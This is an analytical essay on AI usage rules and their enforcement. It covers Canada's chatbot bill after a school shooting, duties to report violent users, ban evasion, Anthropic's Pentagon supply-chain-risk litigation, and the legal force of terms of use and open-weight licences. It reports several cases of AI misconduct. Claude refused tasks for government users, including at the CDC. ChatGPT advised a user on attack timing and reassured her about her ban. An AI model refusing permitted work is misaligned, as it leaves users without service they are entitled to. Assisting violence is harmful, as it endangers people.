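Canada's government introduced Bill C-34 on June 10, 2026, after public anger over the shooting. The bill would require companies that run chatbots to act "responsibly" and to have crisis intervention protocols for self-harm, suicide and violence, according to The Canadian Press' *Feds’ AI bill good ‘first step’* (2026). Much depends on the details of these protocols, which could involve anything from showing a helpline number to phoning the police. Wyatt Tessari L'Allié, founder of Artificial Intelligence Governance and Safety Canada, said the bill as a whole also depends on its details.

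The computer scientist Kevin Leyton-Brown said Ottawa would have to go further than the bill to deal with chatbots' sycophancy, their tendency to agree with and flatter users (Ridder, 2026, *AI safety advocates say bill a good ‘first step’ on regulation*). Academics and lawyers quoted in Al-Bilad's *كندا تسعى لتقييد روبوتات الدردشة بعد حادث إطلاق نار مميت في مدرسة* (2026) warned that loopholes and slow implementation could undermine the bill.

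Department of Justice Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026), a statement on the bill's effects on constitutional rights, lists freedom of expression and protection against unreasonable searches among the rights involved. A developer that voluntarily refers a user to the police is a private company passing on what it found. If a law required it to search conversations and report the results, a defendant could argue that the company had searched on the state's behalf.

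EU law already imposed a duty to report before the shooting. Under Article 18 of the Digital Services Act, a hosting service must promptly inform the authorities if it learns of information that makes it suspect that a crime threatening someone's life or safety has happened or is likely to happen. Suspicion is a lower standard than credible and imminent planning, so OpenAI might have had to report a similar user in France. That depends on whether ChatGPT counts as a hosting service for private conversations, which is unsettled. The same question determines whether a banned European user has a right to be told the reasons for the ban.

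American federal law requires online services to report apparent child sexual abuse material that they know about, but it does not require them to look for it. A similar rule for threats would not force developers to search private conversations. But a company could avoid the duty to report by reviewing fewer conversations, and the developers that review the most would face the greatest legal risk.

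### Arguments for and against a duty to report

The best argument for reporting is that the developer and the police each have only part of the evidence. OpenAI had read Van Rootselaar's messages but presumably did not know that officers had removed guns from her home. The RCMP knew about the guns but not the messages. Either part alone might have seemed inconclusive, and only a referral could have combined them before the attack.

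A ban is a poor substitute for a referral to the police, because only the user learns that the company has noticed her. According to NPR, ChatGPT told Van Rootselaar that since nobody had contacted her, her ban was almost certainly just enforcement of OpenAI's terms.

The main practical argument against a wide duty to tell the police is the number of false alarms. A service might have 100 million users, 100 of whom are preparing an attack. If the developer refers 80 of them and wrongly refers one in 10,000 of the other users, the police receive about 10,080 reports, and fewer than 1% concern an attacker. Officers could close many of these reports after checking their records, but thousands of people might still get a visit about a novel, a joke or something they wrote while upset.

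Some of those people would be unwell but harmless. Unwanted violent thoughts are a common symptom of obsessive-compulsive disorder, and people who have them usually find them horrifying. If users learn that describing such thoughts may lead to a police visit, some will keep quiet, and a chatbot cannot then direct them to help. In countries where the police treat criticism of the government as a threat, a wide duty to report would also endanger users who have no violent thoughts.

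A mistaken police referral is also much harder to undo than a mistaken ban. After OpenAI wrongly suspended accounts in June 2026, it could reopen them within a day. If it had also reported each user to the police, it could have sent a correction but not undone a search or an arrest.

Lawsuits could push developers to report too many users to the police. OpenAI's terms limit what a wrongly reported user can recover, while the families of murder victims can seek damages without that limit. A developer that considers only its own costs would therefore report doubtful cases, leaving its users with less protection than people who never agreed to its terms.

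These objections are strong against a duty to report every violent conversation that software flags, but weaker against a duty limited to cases where trained people have read the conversations, banned the user for violence and found the danger credible, whether or not it is imminent. The police would get far fewer reports, and a person would have assessed each one. A specialist body could also sort the reports first, as the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children does with abuse material, giving a worried reviewer an option between calling the police and telling nobody.

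A narrow duty would still let the developer decide whether a threat is credible. The Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs allege that the process failed at this step. A law could address that by letting reviewers refer cases to the police themselves, or by requiring the company to record why it overruled them.

### When a banned user comes back

A ban applies to an account, and Van Rootselaar opened another. According to the lawsuit, she asked ChatGPT more than 100 questions about explosives and about modifying guns and magazines between June 2025 and the shooting. NPR reports that she began the attack on the school less than three hours after ChatGPT advised her on its timing.

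OpenAI could therefore have detected some signs of danger after the ban, because the conversations were still passing through its systems, but it failed to connect them to the person it had banned. When a banned user opens a new account, the ban can make detection harder, because the new account lacks the history that would make an ambiguous question look worrying. On a new account, a reviewer may take a question about a rifle magazine for a hobbyist's, even though the same question would look like a warning sign on an account already flagged for gun violence.

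If the plaintiffs are right that she used the same device for both accounts, OpenAI had an obvious clue that they belonged to the same person, though a shared device is weak evidence on its own. Families share tablets and schools share computers, so a developer that automatically banned every account on a flagged device would punish siblings and classmates. When the first ban was for violence, the developer could instead send the new account to a human reviewer who can see the old one. That would have been enough here, and it would harm an innocent sibling much less.

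Checking everyone's identity would make bans harder to evade, but hundreds of millions of people would have to hand over documents because of a very few dangerous users. Some would lose access by mistake, as Russians living abroad say they did when Anthropic checked their passports. Even a perfect check would keep a banned user off only one company's service. That user could still switch to a competitor that didn't know about the ban, or run an open-weight model on their own computer.

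How much ban evasion matters depends on what the ban is for. A ban that spammers can evade still does some good, because opening new accounts takes them time and money. Someone planning a murder needs only one working account, so a ban may cause a short delay. A referral to the police concerns the person, so it still applies if she changes accounts or chatbots.

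## When the user is a government: Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

Governments that buy access to AI models accept the developer's rules by contract, as businesses do, but a government that dislikes a rule has powers that a banned subscriber lacks. In early 2026 the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, demanded that Anthropic drop its last two restrictions on military use. Anthropic refused, and the department designated it a supply-chain risk, a label for suppliers whose products could endanger government systems.

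### How the armed forces became customers

OpenAI's usage policies listed "military and warfare" among the forbidden uses until January 10, 2024, when the company rewrote them, removing the phrase but keeping a ban on developing or using weapons. It did not mention the military in its changelog. It later said that some national-security work fitted its mission, such as the cybersecurity tools it was helping to develop with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. There was a sensible case for the change, since the old wording arguably barred harmless uses such as an army clerk summarising a leave policy, but it also opened a large market to OpenAI.

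Anthropic kept its public rules and negotiated looser ones for the military. The fullest public account is the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the ruling in one of Anthropic's two lawsuits. American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024, and since March 2025 the Pentagon has had special models called Claude Gov. By January 2026 the military version of the usage policy allowed offensive cyber operations, some intelligence collection and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but it had always prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

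The Pentagon did not object to those two prohibitions at first. While they were in force, it gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing the military policy and could not see the Pentagon's prompts. Claude Gov had a monitor that scored prompts for risk, but Anthropic could not read the scores and the monitor could not block anything. Anthropic therefore had to rely on the Pentagon's promise to comply, whereas a filter screens the public's questions to Claude Fable 5 about viruses.

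### The two exclusions

In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon began to discuss putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's AI platform. The department told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses", and in January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, ordered that similar wording be added to all the department's AI contracts. Anthropic agreed to give up most of its remaining restrictions but kept the two on autonomous weapons and surveillance.

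Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended the restriction on autonomous weapons by arguing that Claude was not yet reliable enough to select and attack targets without a human, given the harm a mistake might cause. A better model could remove that objection, but it would strengthen his objection to mass surveillance, because he thought AI made possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. For example, an agency might lawfully obtain citizens' location records, purchases and public posts separately, and a model could then combine them into a profile of each citizen.

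The government rejected any restrictions, citing national security, according to Metz in *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk*. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Pentagon, also complained that Anthropic's leaders had told him in December that the department would have to call the company in real time to get an exception. If that is accurate, the objection is serious, because a commander under attack cannot wait for a software company to respond. The California court found no evidence that Anthropic had asked for any part in operational decisions beyond its usage policy.

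An Anthropic executive added to the distrust in January by questioning a contractor about the use of Claude in a military operation abroad. Press reports in the court record connect the exchange to Palantir, a software company that works for the Pentagon, and to the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on January 3, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Anthropic suggested that there had been a misunderstanding, and Amodei told the Pentagon that the company did not object to that use.

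On February 24 Hegseth met Amodei, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept all lawful uses. If the company refused, he said, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or perhaps invoke the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what national defence needs. Amodei publicly refused on February 26. He wrote that the department, "not private companies, makes military decisions", but that Anthropic could not in good conscience provide the access the department wanted.

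### The designation

On the afternoon of February 27, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. About an hour later, Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could "conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic". Read literally, this barred military contractors from using Claude even for work unrelated to the military.

The formal designation, dated March 3, was narrower. It excluded Anthropic from Pentagon systems and from contract work on them. Mayer Brown's *Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation Takes Effect* (2026) called it the first such designation of an American company. The government later told the California court that contractors could still use Claude for work unrelated to the Pentagon, according to the law firm Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*.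 By then more than a hundred business customers had contacted Anthropic with doubts about staying. The company estimated that the full set of measures would cut its defence-related revenue by 50% to 100% and cost it several billion dollars in 2026.

Negotiations continued after the designation. The next day, March 4, Michael sent Amodei new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

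Hegseth had relied on two statutes, and challenges under them go to different courts, so Anthropic filed two suits on March 9. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin blocked the measures, including one designation, on March 26 while her case continued. In April the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, refused to suspend the designation under the other statute, so it remained in force. The court weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judges managing the military's technology during a war, according to MeriTalk.

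### The California ruling

Lin ruled for Anthropic on August 27. Her case concerned Section 3252 of Title 10, which Congress passed because it feared attacks through the global trade in computer equipment. The statute defines a supply-chain risk as the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage a national-security system, maliciously introduce an unwanted function or "otherwise subvert" it. Lin held that this covers hidden acts such as planting malicious code, but not a company's open insistence on a contract term, however stubborn.

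She also found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its speech, which the First Amendment forbids. A company claiming retaliation has to show that its speech was protected, that the government's response would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial reason for the response. The government can then win if it proves it would have done the same without the speech.

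Much of the evidence on motive came from the government's own documents. Michael wrote in his four-page memorandum, the only analysis behind the designation, that the risk had grown partly because Anthropic was acting in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Hegseth attacked the company's "sanctimonious rhetoric" in his announcement, one day after Amodei's public refusal.

The government replied that it had made the designation because Anthropic refused the contract term, not because of anything the company said in public. Lin answered that the same restrictions had applied for two years without anyone calling them a security risk. But Hegseth had introduced the "any lawful use" requirement only in January, so Anthropic's refusal of it was new, which weakens Lin's point. The breadth of the measures is better evidence against the government's account. A need for unrestricted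 military AI cannot explain why civilian agencies had to drop Claude, or why Hegseth tried to stop contractors from doing unrelated business with Anthropic. The government conceded that he had no legal authority to restrict contractors in this way.

#### The missing notice

Lin held that the Constitution entitled Anthropic to notice and a chance to respond before the designation. Michael had warned that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude in the middle of an operation. Anthropic presented undisputed evidence that a deployed model does not change, that the company cannot reach it, and that the Pentagon tests every new version before using it. The government then dropped the claim and argued instead that Anthropic might tamper with a future version. With notice, Anthropic could have cleared up the original mistake in an exchange of letters in February.

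The department also broke its own procedures. Its regulations require a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael wrote it instead, while he was negotiating with Anthropic. The record contains no discussion of milder measures, although the statute allows a designation only if none is reasonably available.

Anthropic asked the government for more procedure than it promises its own consumers, whose accounts it can close without notice. The positions are legally consistent because the constitutional duty to give notice binds the state and not a private company. But in both cases, the reason to give notice first is that whoever imposes the penalty may have misunderstood what happened.

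Lin rejected one of Anthropic's claims, that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers. She also left the Pentagon free to buy from other companies. The government was expected to appeal, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026).

### The appeals court's ruling

The D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation by 2 votes to 1 on September 25, in a case concerning the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. According to *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the Act covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product, maliciously introduce an unwanted function, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" its design or operation so as to "surveil, deny, disrupt, or otherwise manipulate" its use.

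Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, read those words broadly. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), a critical commentary from a technology trade association, quotes the definitions they used. "Manipulate" means to "skillfully arrange, operate, or control", and "deny" means to "decline to grant or allow". Neither requires a bad motive. The majority accepted that Anthropic's intentions might be noble but held that the definition depends on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

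The majority then applied the definition to Claude. Anthropic trains restrictions into its models, which had more than once stopped Claude from doing tasks for government users. The company might be unable to change a deployed copy, but it shapes each new version, and the military cannot keep using an old one forever. The dispute over the January operation had also left the department unsure whether Claude would work when needed. Hegseth could therefore make "a clean break" instead of examining every contractor's use of Claude.

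On notice, the majority held that the need for speed justified the Pentagon in excluding Anthropic before hearing its response. The Pentagon had sent its supporting documents on March 19 and rejected Anthropic's response on June 3. On speech, the majority held that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for supporting stricter regulation of AI.

| | Northern District of California, August 27 | D.C. Circuit, September 25 |
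|---|---|---|
| Statute | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
| Source of the risk | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| Broadest verb | "otherwise subvert" | "otherwise manipulate" |
| Reason for the designation | Anthropic's public criticism | Anthropic's refusal of a contract term |
| Notice beforehand | Required | Not required, given the urgency |
| Result | Designation set aside | Designation upheld |

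The appeals court said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower statute, so the rulings are compatible on definitions. They are harder to reconcile on motive, because both concern the same decision by the same man. They differ partly because the judges considered different speech. The majority asked whether the Pentagon had punished Anthropic for its views on regulation, and there is little evidence that it had. Lin asked whether the Pentagon had punished the company for airing the contract dispute in public, which Michael comes close to admitting in his memorandum.

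#### Contract terms and training

The majority's argument depends on treating usage policy rules and the refusals trained into a model as the same kind of restriction. The best-documented refusals happened in 2025 at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. The two exclusions in dispute were contract clauses, and Claude Gov might well have complied if an officer had asked it to do something they prohibited.

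The majority could answer that a company willing to lose a $200 million agreement over a principle might train that principle into its next model. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reports that the government's lawyer, Sharon Swingle, warned at the May hearing of a "very real prospect of new red lines". That possibility is real, but it isn't unique to Anthropic, because every leading developer trains its models to refuse some requests. The government also conceded in California that Claude was no riskier than any other opaque model. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box", a description that applies to the whole industry.

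#### The dissent

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson thought "manipulate" should take its meaning from the words around it. She argued that in a list with "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function", it refers to deliberately subversive acts carried out by deception, and that Congress did not intend the law for "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" that the government dislikes. She also warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same label.

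The text gives the majority some support. Congress wrote "any person" in 2018 where the older law had "an adversary", and it attached "maliciously" to only one of the verbs, which suggests that it required malice only where it meant to. But the majority's definitions are too broad. A program that stops working when its licence expires would meet them, because its maker skilfully arranged for it to stop and now declines to allow its use. Much of the Pentagon's software would then be a supply-chain risk. Henderson's reading avoids this result and still leaves the department free to stop buying software whose terms it dislikes. *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (Frazier 2026) adds that Congress's explanations of the law point to a different kind of threat from the one the majority derived from dictionary definitions.

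### The request for a rehearing

On October 13, Anthropic asked either the same three judges or the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argues that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without any evidence of hostility, and that he skipped the notice Congress required, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026).

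The request was still pending on November 20, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably take the case. He pointed to three major cases since 2018 in which it had reversed rulings that had favoured the executive. These cases show that the court is willing to reverse such rulings, but estimating the odds also requires knowing how many similar requests it turned down.

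The designation under the 2018 Act still stands. In Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*, lawyers advise contractors to consider whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely. For a firm with both Pentagon and civilian work, that may be cheaper than proving which work each employee used Claude for. The designation can therefore have some of the effect of Hegseth's wider ban, which the government no longer defends.

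### OpenAI's approval rule

OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic. In a memo to his staff, Amodei called the safeguards in that agreement "safety theater", though he was not a neutral judge, since Anthropic had just lost the customer to OpenAI.

On November 20, 2026, OpenAI extended its approval rule for national-security and intelligence customers to law enforcement. A city police force now needs OpenAI's approval to summarise body-camera footage with ChatGPT. OpenAI can also grant its partners exceptions, which presumably cover some of the weapons work that both companies ban for the public.

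| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point for government security work | Needs approval | The public policy applies unless a contract changes it |
| Who can get looser terms | Approved partners | Certain government customers |
| Uses it refused to sell the Pentagon | None named in the approval rule | Autonomous lethal weapons and mass surveillance of Americans |
| What the public can see | That approval is required | That tailored contracts exist, and the two refusals |

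Formally, OpenAI has the broader veto, since it can refuse any national-security use, while Anthropic excluded two. For a general, the timing of a refusal probably matters more than its breadth. If OpenAI refuses before a contract begins, the Pentagon can find another supplier, but a standing exclusion may cause an argument during an operation. If OpenAI approves a customer once for every lawful purpose, its rule restricts very little afterwards. If it approves each use separately, it could face the same demand that Anthropic did.

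Citizens learn less from OpenAI's rule than from Anthropic's. Someone worried about surveillance knows what Anthropic refused to sell because the company said so and faced consequences for refusing. OpenAI does not publish its approvals, so that person cannot tell whether it has granted or refused a similar request.

### Whether a company may refuse

Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations. Voters can remove a president, and Congress can cut off money for a war, but nobody elected Amodei, and his company can rewrite its usage policy whenever it likes. If the few developers of the most capable models all adopted the same exclusion, they would in effect be making military policy for the United States. That was not the case in February 2026. Hegseth told Anthropic that he had many other vendors who had never raised such concerns.

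The phrase "any lawful use" also leaves open what is lawful. Government lawyers decide that first, often in secret, and a court may never hear the question. A supplier who doubts their judgement, or who thinks the law has fallen behind the technology, does not break or override any law by declining to supply. But a new Act of Congress would be a better remedy for an outdated surveillance law, because it would bind every agency and supplier. Anthropic's clause did little more than send the Pentagon to a competitor, so it neither protected the public well nor gave Anthropic much of a veto.

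Refusing to sell a product for a particular use is normally an ordinary business decision. In 2016 Pfizer barred its distributors from reselling seven of its drugs to prisons for executions. Few people would say this gave Pfizer control of criminal justice. The many American states where capital punishment was lawful could still look for the drugs elsewhere.

The comparison has limits, because an army depends on its suppliers day to day in a way that a prison does not. A supplier that could shut down a weapon mid-battle over a disputed clause would be dangerous even if it was right about the clause. A responsible contract would therefore name the excluded uses in advance, rule out any sudden cut-off and provide for a handover. Anthropic's position came fairly close to this. The company could not switch Claude off, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.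 The real-time phone call that Michael described would have been the weak point, and the two sides could have negotiated its removal.

The Pentagon is equally entitled not to buy, and it has a fair interest in keeping restricted models out of its contractors' weapons, which it could do through its own contracts. But as the blog Notice & Comment observes, it chose a rarely used security law over ordinary procurement. That choice penalized Anthropic for refusing, which is much harder to defend than changing suppliers.

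If Claude was essential to the Pentagon, using the Defense Production Act would have been more honest, though it is uncertain whether that law can force a developer to drop a usage restriction. The government would have had to argue publicly that it needed Anthropic's model, days before it declared the same model too dangerous to use.

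## Whether courts would enforce the rules: open-weight licences, rival models and outside testers

The Pentagon refused Anthropic's terms, but most users accept a developer's terms with a click, and some then break them. A developer can close those users' accounts without going to court, but it needs a court to get compensation or to stop someone who has no account.

In *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2025), Henderson, a computer scientist at Princeton, and Lemley, a law professor at Stanford, argue that many of AI developers' usage rules are probably unenforceable. They found that developers had suspended accounts, but none had sought money or a court order for a breach of its terms of use.

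### What a developer may own

Suppose a start-up in Chicago opens a ChatGPT account in its own name, collects a million answers and trains a rival chatbot on them. OpenAI would be in the strongest position if it owned the copyright in the answers, because copyright binds even people who never agreed to its terms.

OpenAI probably doesn't own the copyright in its models' output. The US Copyright Office registers only what a human has created. It gives the example of a user who asks a model for a poem about copyright law in the style of Shakespeare. The model determines the rhymes, words and structure, so the poem has no human author. A user who heavily edits or arranges the output can own that contribution, but OpenAI contributes even less to a particular answer than the user does. Its terms also assign to the user any rights it may have in the output. Karim (2026), in *Stealing the mind of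 a machine*, raised the same doubt about copyright after Anthropic accused rivals of copying Claude.

The developer's copyright claim to the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its answers, is also doubtful. Engineers choose the data and the training method, but software sets the individual numbers. Copyright also excludes procedures and methods of operation, and the weights are arguably nothing more than that. The best counterargument is that courts protect machine code, even though hardly anyone can read it. Henderson and Lemley answer that machine code is a translation of a program that a person wrote, whereas nobody wrote the weights in any form. Their answer is persuasive, but no American court appears to have decided the point.

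Developers could also claim copyright in the training data or in the software that runs the model. But most of the training data belongs to other people, and a developer that told a court its model contains protected works would be helping the authors who are suing it. The software is probably protected, but a competitor can write its own.

### What a contract can add

The start-up in Chicago did agree to OpenAI's terms. American courts usually enforce terms that a user has to click to accept, and are more sceptical of terms that sit behind a link. Henderson and Lemley regard these requirements as minimal, so a careful developer can form a valid contract. Preemption, the rule that federal law overrides conflicting state law, is a harder problem, because contracts are governed by state law and federal copyright law may override some of their terms.

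Congress chose what copyright would leave unprotected as well as what it would protect. A company that could use a contract to forbid copying unprotected material would in effect have a private copyright. The Copyright Act therefore displaces state-law rights equivalent to copyright, and most courts apply this rule even when the material has no copyright protection. A state-law claim survives only if it has an extra element that makes it different in kind from a copyright claim.

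Appeals courts disagree about whether a promise is enough of an extra element:

- In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), a man bought a telephone directory on disc and put the listings online, although the licence in the box allowed only non-commercial use. The Seventh Circuit, which covers Chicago, enforced the licence. It reasoned that a contract binds only the people who make it, so it is not equivalent to copyright.
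- In *ML Genius v. Google* (2022), a lyrics website accused Google of copying its transcriptions in breach of its terms. The website did not own the lyrics. The Second Circuit, which covers New York, held that copyright law overrode the contract claim.

Henderson and Lemley consider the lyrics case almost identical to a case about training a model on a chatbot's answers. OpenAI might therefore win a suit against a start-up in Chicago but lose the same suit in New York.

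A contract claim can also fail because it obstructs the purposes of the Copyright Act, even if it passes the test of equivalence. Judge William Alsup used this reasoning in *X Corp. v. Bright Data* (2024), in which the owner of the social network X sued a company for collecting and selling users' public posts, which X did not own. Alsup objected to "a massive regime of adhesive terms" that would change the rights of hundreds of millions of people, and distinguished it from a contract negotiated by two sophisticated parties. His decision does not bind other judges, but he sat in San Francisco, where OpenAI's terms require lawsuits to be filed (most consumer disputes go to arbitration instead). Henderson and Lemley are unsure which side the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for that region, would take.

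Enforceability also depends on the kind of rule. They expect bans on training rival models to be the least likely to hold up in court, because these come closest to controlling copying. Rules against harmful uses are more likely to be enforced. A ban on impersonation, for example, protects the person impersonated, which is not an aim of copyright law.

Even a valid contract binds only those who agree to it. If a ChatGPT user posts a collection of answers online and another company trains a model on it, that company has no agreement with OpenAI to break. OpenAI could try to sue the user, but it generally lets people share their output, and the user may have little money. Henderson and Lemley add that damages would be hard to calculate even if the user had broken the contract.

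### The case for the developers

The main weakness in this argument is that many of the rulings behind it concern public web pages. A laboratory that opens thousands of accounts under false names does more than breach the terms of use, and Henderson and Lemley accept that evading a login gives a developer "more successful and well-tested claims".

One such claim is under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the federal law against hacking. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that a person allowed to use a computer system does not break the Act merely by using the system for a forbidden purpose. That rules out most claims based only on a usage policy. But in *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), the Ninth Circuit held that a company broke the Act by continuing to use Facebook after Facebook withdrew its permission. A banned laboratory that returns under another name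 is in a similar position.

Developers could also sue under trade secret law, although it allows reverse engineering (working out how a product functions by studying it). Legal Layer's *When Does Distilling GPT Become Theft?* argues that the terms a user has accepted can turn lawful reverse engineering into misappropriation. Henderson and Lemley doubt that standard terms can do this, because a company could then cancel a right that the law deliberately preserves. A developer would avoid that difficulty if the user had opened false accounts, since the federal statute lists misrepresentation as an improper way to acquire a secret.

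The developer would still have to identify the secret. Beck Reed Riden's *Understanding AI Distillation In The Trade Secret Context* points out that the copier only needs to send queries and record the answers, without stealing weights or breaking into a server. Any customer can get those answers, so the developer would have to argue that millions of them together reveal something that a few do not. An appeals court accepted a similar argument in *Compulife v. Newman* (2020), about a database of insurance quotes that anyone could look up one at a time.

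These replies are strong against mass copying through deception, but weak against the start-up in Chicago, which used its own name and paid its bill. They don't help at all against a company that finds the answers online.

### Whether anyone has sued

As of early December 2026, none of the large developers appears to have sued anyone for breaking its usage policy or its ban on training rival models. A few lawsuits have been similar. In December 2024 Microsoft sued a group that had used stolen customer credentials to produce harmful images with OpenAI's models, but it relied mainly on laws against hacking and racketeering. In February 2025 OpenEvidence, which makes an AI system for doctors, sued a competitor for breach of its terms, among other claims, alleging that the competitor had used a false medical identity to extract the system's hidden instructions. No court seems to have ruled on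 those terms.

The law firm Proskauer (2025) describes a similar dispute, in which the legal publisher Fastcase alleges that the company Alexi used a database of court decisions licensed from Fastcase to train and run a competing AI product. Alexi denies any breach. Fastcase's claim has a firmer basis because the two companies had signed a licence for a defined purpose, which is much closer to the negotiated contract that Alsup set apart than to terms posted on a website. A win for Fastcase would therefore be weak evidence that OpenAI could enforce its own terms.

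OpenAI may have passed up a good test case. According to AI Productivity's *Musk Testifies xAI Trained Grok on OpenAI Models, Putting Distillation on Trial*, Elon Musk testified that his company xAI had trained its chatbot on OpenAI's models. xAI is a rich American company, so OpenAI would not face the usual difficulties of suing an anonymous or foreign defendant.

Henderson and Lemley suggest a reason for such restraint. Developers train their models on material from other people's websites, whose terms often forbid it. A developer that persuaded a court to enforce posted terms would give those websites a precedent to use against it. Reddit sued Anthropic in June 2025 over alleged scraping, partly for breach of Reddit's user agreement.

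### Licences for open-weight models

The developer of an open-weight model depends on the law to enforce its rules far more than OpenAI does. Other people run the model on their own computers, so the developer can't see requests, filter them or close accounts. When an American government agency asked about the risks of open models in 2024, Meta pointed to the usage policy for its Llama 2 model.

Ordinary open-source software licences work through copyright. The owner permits copying on certain conditions, and anyone who breaks one loses permission and becomes an infringer. If nobody owns a copyright in the weights, users never needed permission, and the conditions become much harder to enforce. A contract could still bind someone who clicks to accept Meta's terms before downloading Llama. But people often repost models with the terms changed or missing, and those who download these copies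 haven't agreed to the original terms.

#### Known breaches

The licences for Stable Diffusion, a family of open-weight image generators, forbid using the models to harass or defame people. Many people have nonetheless used altered versions to make sexual images of real people without their consent. Henderson and Lemley found no case of a developer suing any of them. San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of websites that offered such images in August 2024, but under California's law on unfair business practices, which applied whether or not the licences were valid.

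In 2023 Meta sent takedown requests to a site that hosted unofficial copies of its first Llama model. It gave up as the copies multiplied and people contested the requests. In November 2024 Reuters reported that researchers linked to China's People's Liberation Army had adapted an early Llama model for military use. Meta said this use was unauthorised and against its policy, but it had no way to withdraw the model.

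#### The 500 most downloaded models

Many open-weight models have no usage policy to enforce. In *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) examined the documents accompanying the 500 most downloaded models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing such models, on January 11, 2026.

| Document | Models, of 500 | Share |
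|---|---|---|
| Model card of any kind | 498 | 99.6% |
| Explicit licence | 425 | 85.0% |
| Permissive open-source licence | 307 | 61.4% |
| Usage policy | 106 | 21.2% |

These figures qualify Klyman's 2024 finding that open-weight developers had more restrictions on average than others. He left out developers without a policy, and about four in five of the most-downloaded models have no policy.

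The share depends on how one counts Qwen, Alibaba's family of models, which makes up 19.2% of the sample. Alibaba has published a usage policy for Qwen, but Chae and colleagues did not count it because neither the model cards nor the licences refer to it. Including it would roughly double the share to 40%. Leaving it out seems right for a study of enforcement, because a user could read every document that came with the model without learning that the policy existed.

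Qwen also shows how a usage policy can conflict with a licence. Alibaba releases most Qwen models under Apache 2.0, a standard licence that gives everyone broad rights to use, change and share the work. Someone who uses such a model for a purpose the policy forbids can answer that the licence allowed it. This conflict is hard to avoid because the open-source movement's rules do not let a licence exclude any field of activity.

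Chae and colleagues recommend licences written specifically for open-weight models that include a standard usage policy. These licences would inform users of the rules and remove the conflict with Apache 2.0. The researchers acknowledge that such a licence would not give the developer a copyright in the weights or help the developer find out about breaches.

California's AI Transparency Act requires certain developers to include a licence term obliging licensees to keep the feature that marks content as AI-generated. If a developer discovers that a licensee has disabled the feature, it must revoke the licence within 96 hours. Henderson and Lemley doubt that such a licence term has much force. But the Act itself also requires the licensee to stop using the system after revocation, so that duty does not depend on contract law.

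### Training rival models

OpenAI's November 2026 usage policy has a much longer clause on rival models than its terms of service do. The clause forbids using OpenAI's models or their outputs to produce, select or supply training material for models "intended as alternatives to or substitutes for" OpenAI's own. Training material here includes feedback, such as scores, rankings and corrections, as well as text to imitate. The clause also covers work for another company, even if the user never trains anything.

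| Use of ChatGPT | Under the clause |
|---|---|
| A company trains a rival chatbot on ChatGPT's answers | Forbidden |
| It has ChatGPT score the rival's own answers and trains on the scores | Forbidden |
| A contractor uses ChatGPT to label data for another company's rival chatbot | Forbidden |
| A company compares its chatbot with ChatGPT and publishes the results | Allowed |
| It later trains its chatbot on ChatGPT's answers from that comparison | Forbidden |
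| A hospital trains a small model to sort its X-ray reports | Probably allowed |

The hospital's case is uncertain because OpenAI does not say what counts as a substitute. People use ChatGPT for so many tasks that almost any model that handles text could replace it for some of them.

#### The accusations of 2026

Anthropic says developers commonly and legitimately use distillation, the training of one model on another's outputs, to make smaller versions of their own models. In February 2026 the company accused three Chinese developers of distilling Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges. Euronext's breakdown of the alleged exchanges is more than 13 million for MiniMax, 3.4 million for Moonshot and 150,000, or about 1% of the total, for DeepSeek, the best known of the three.

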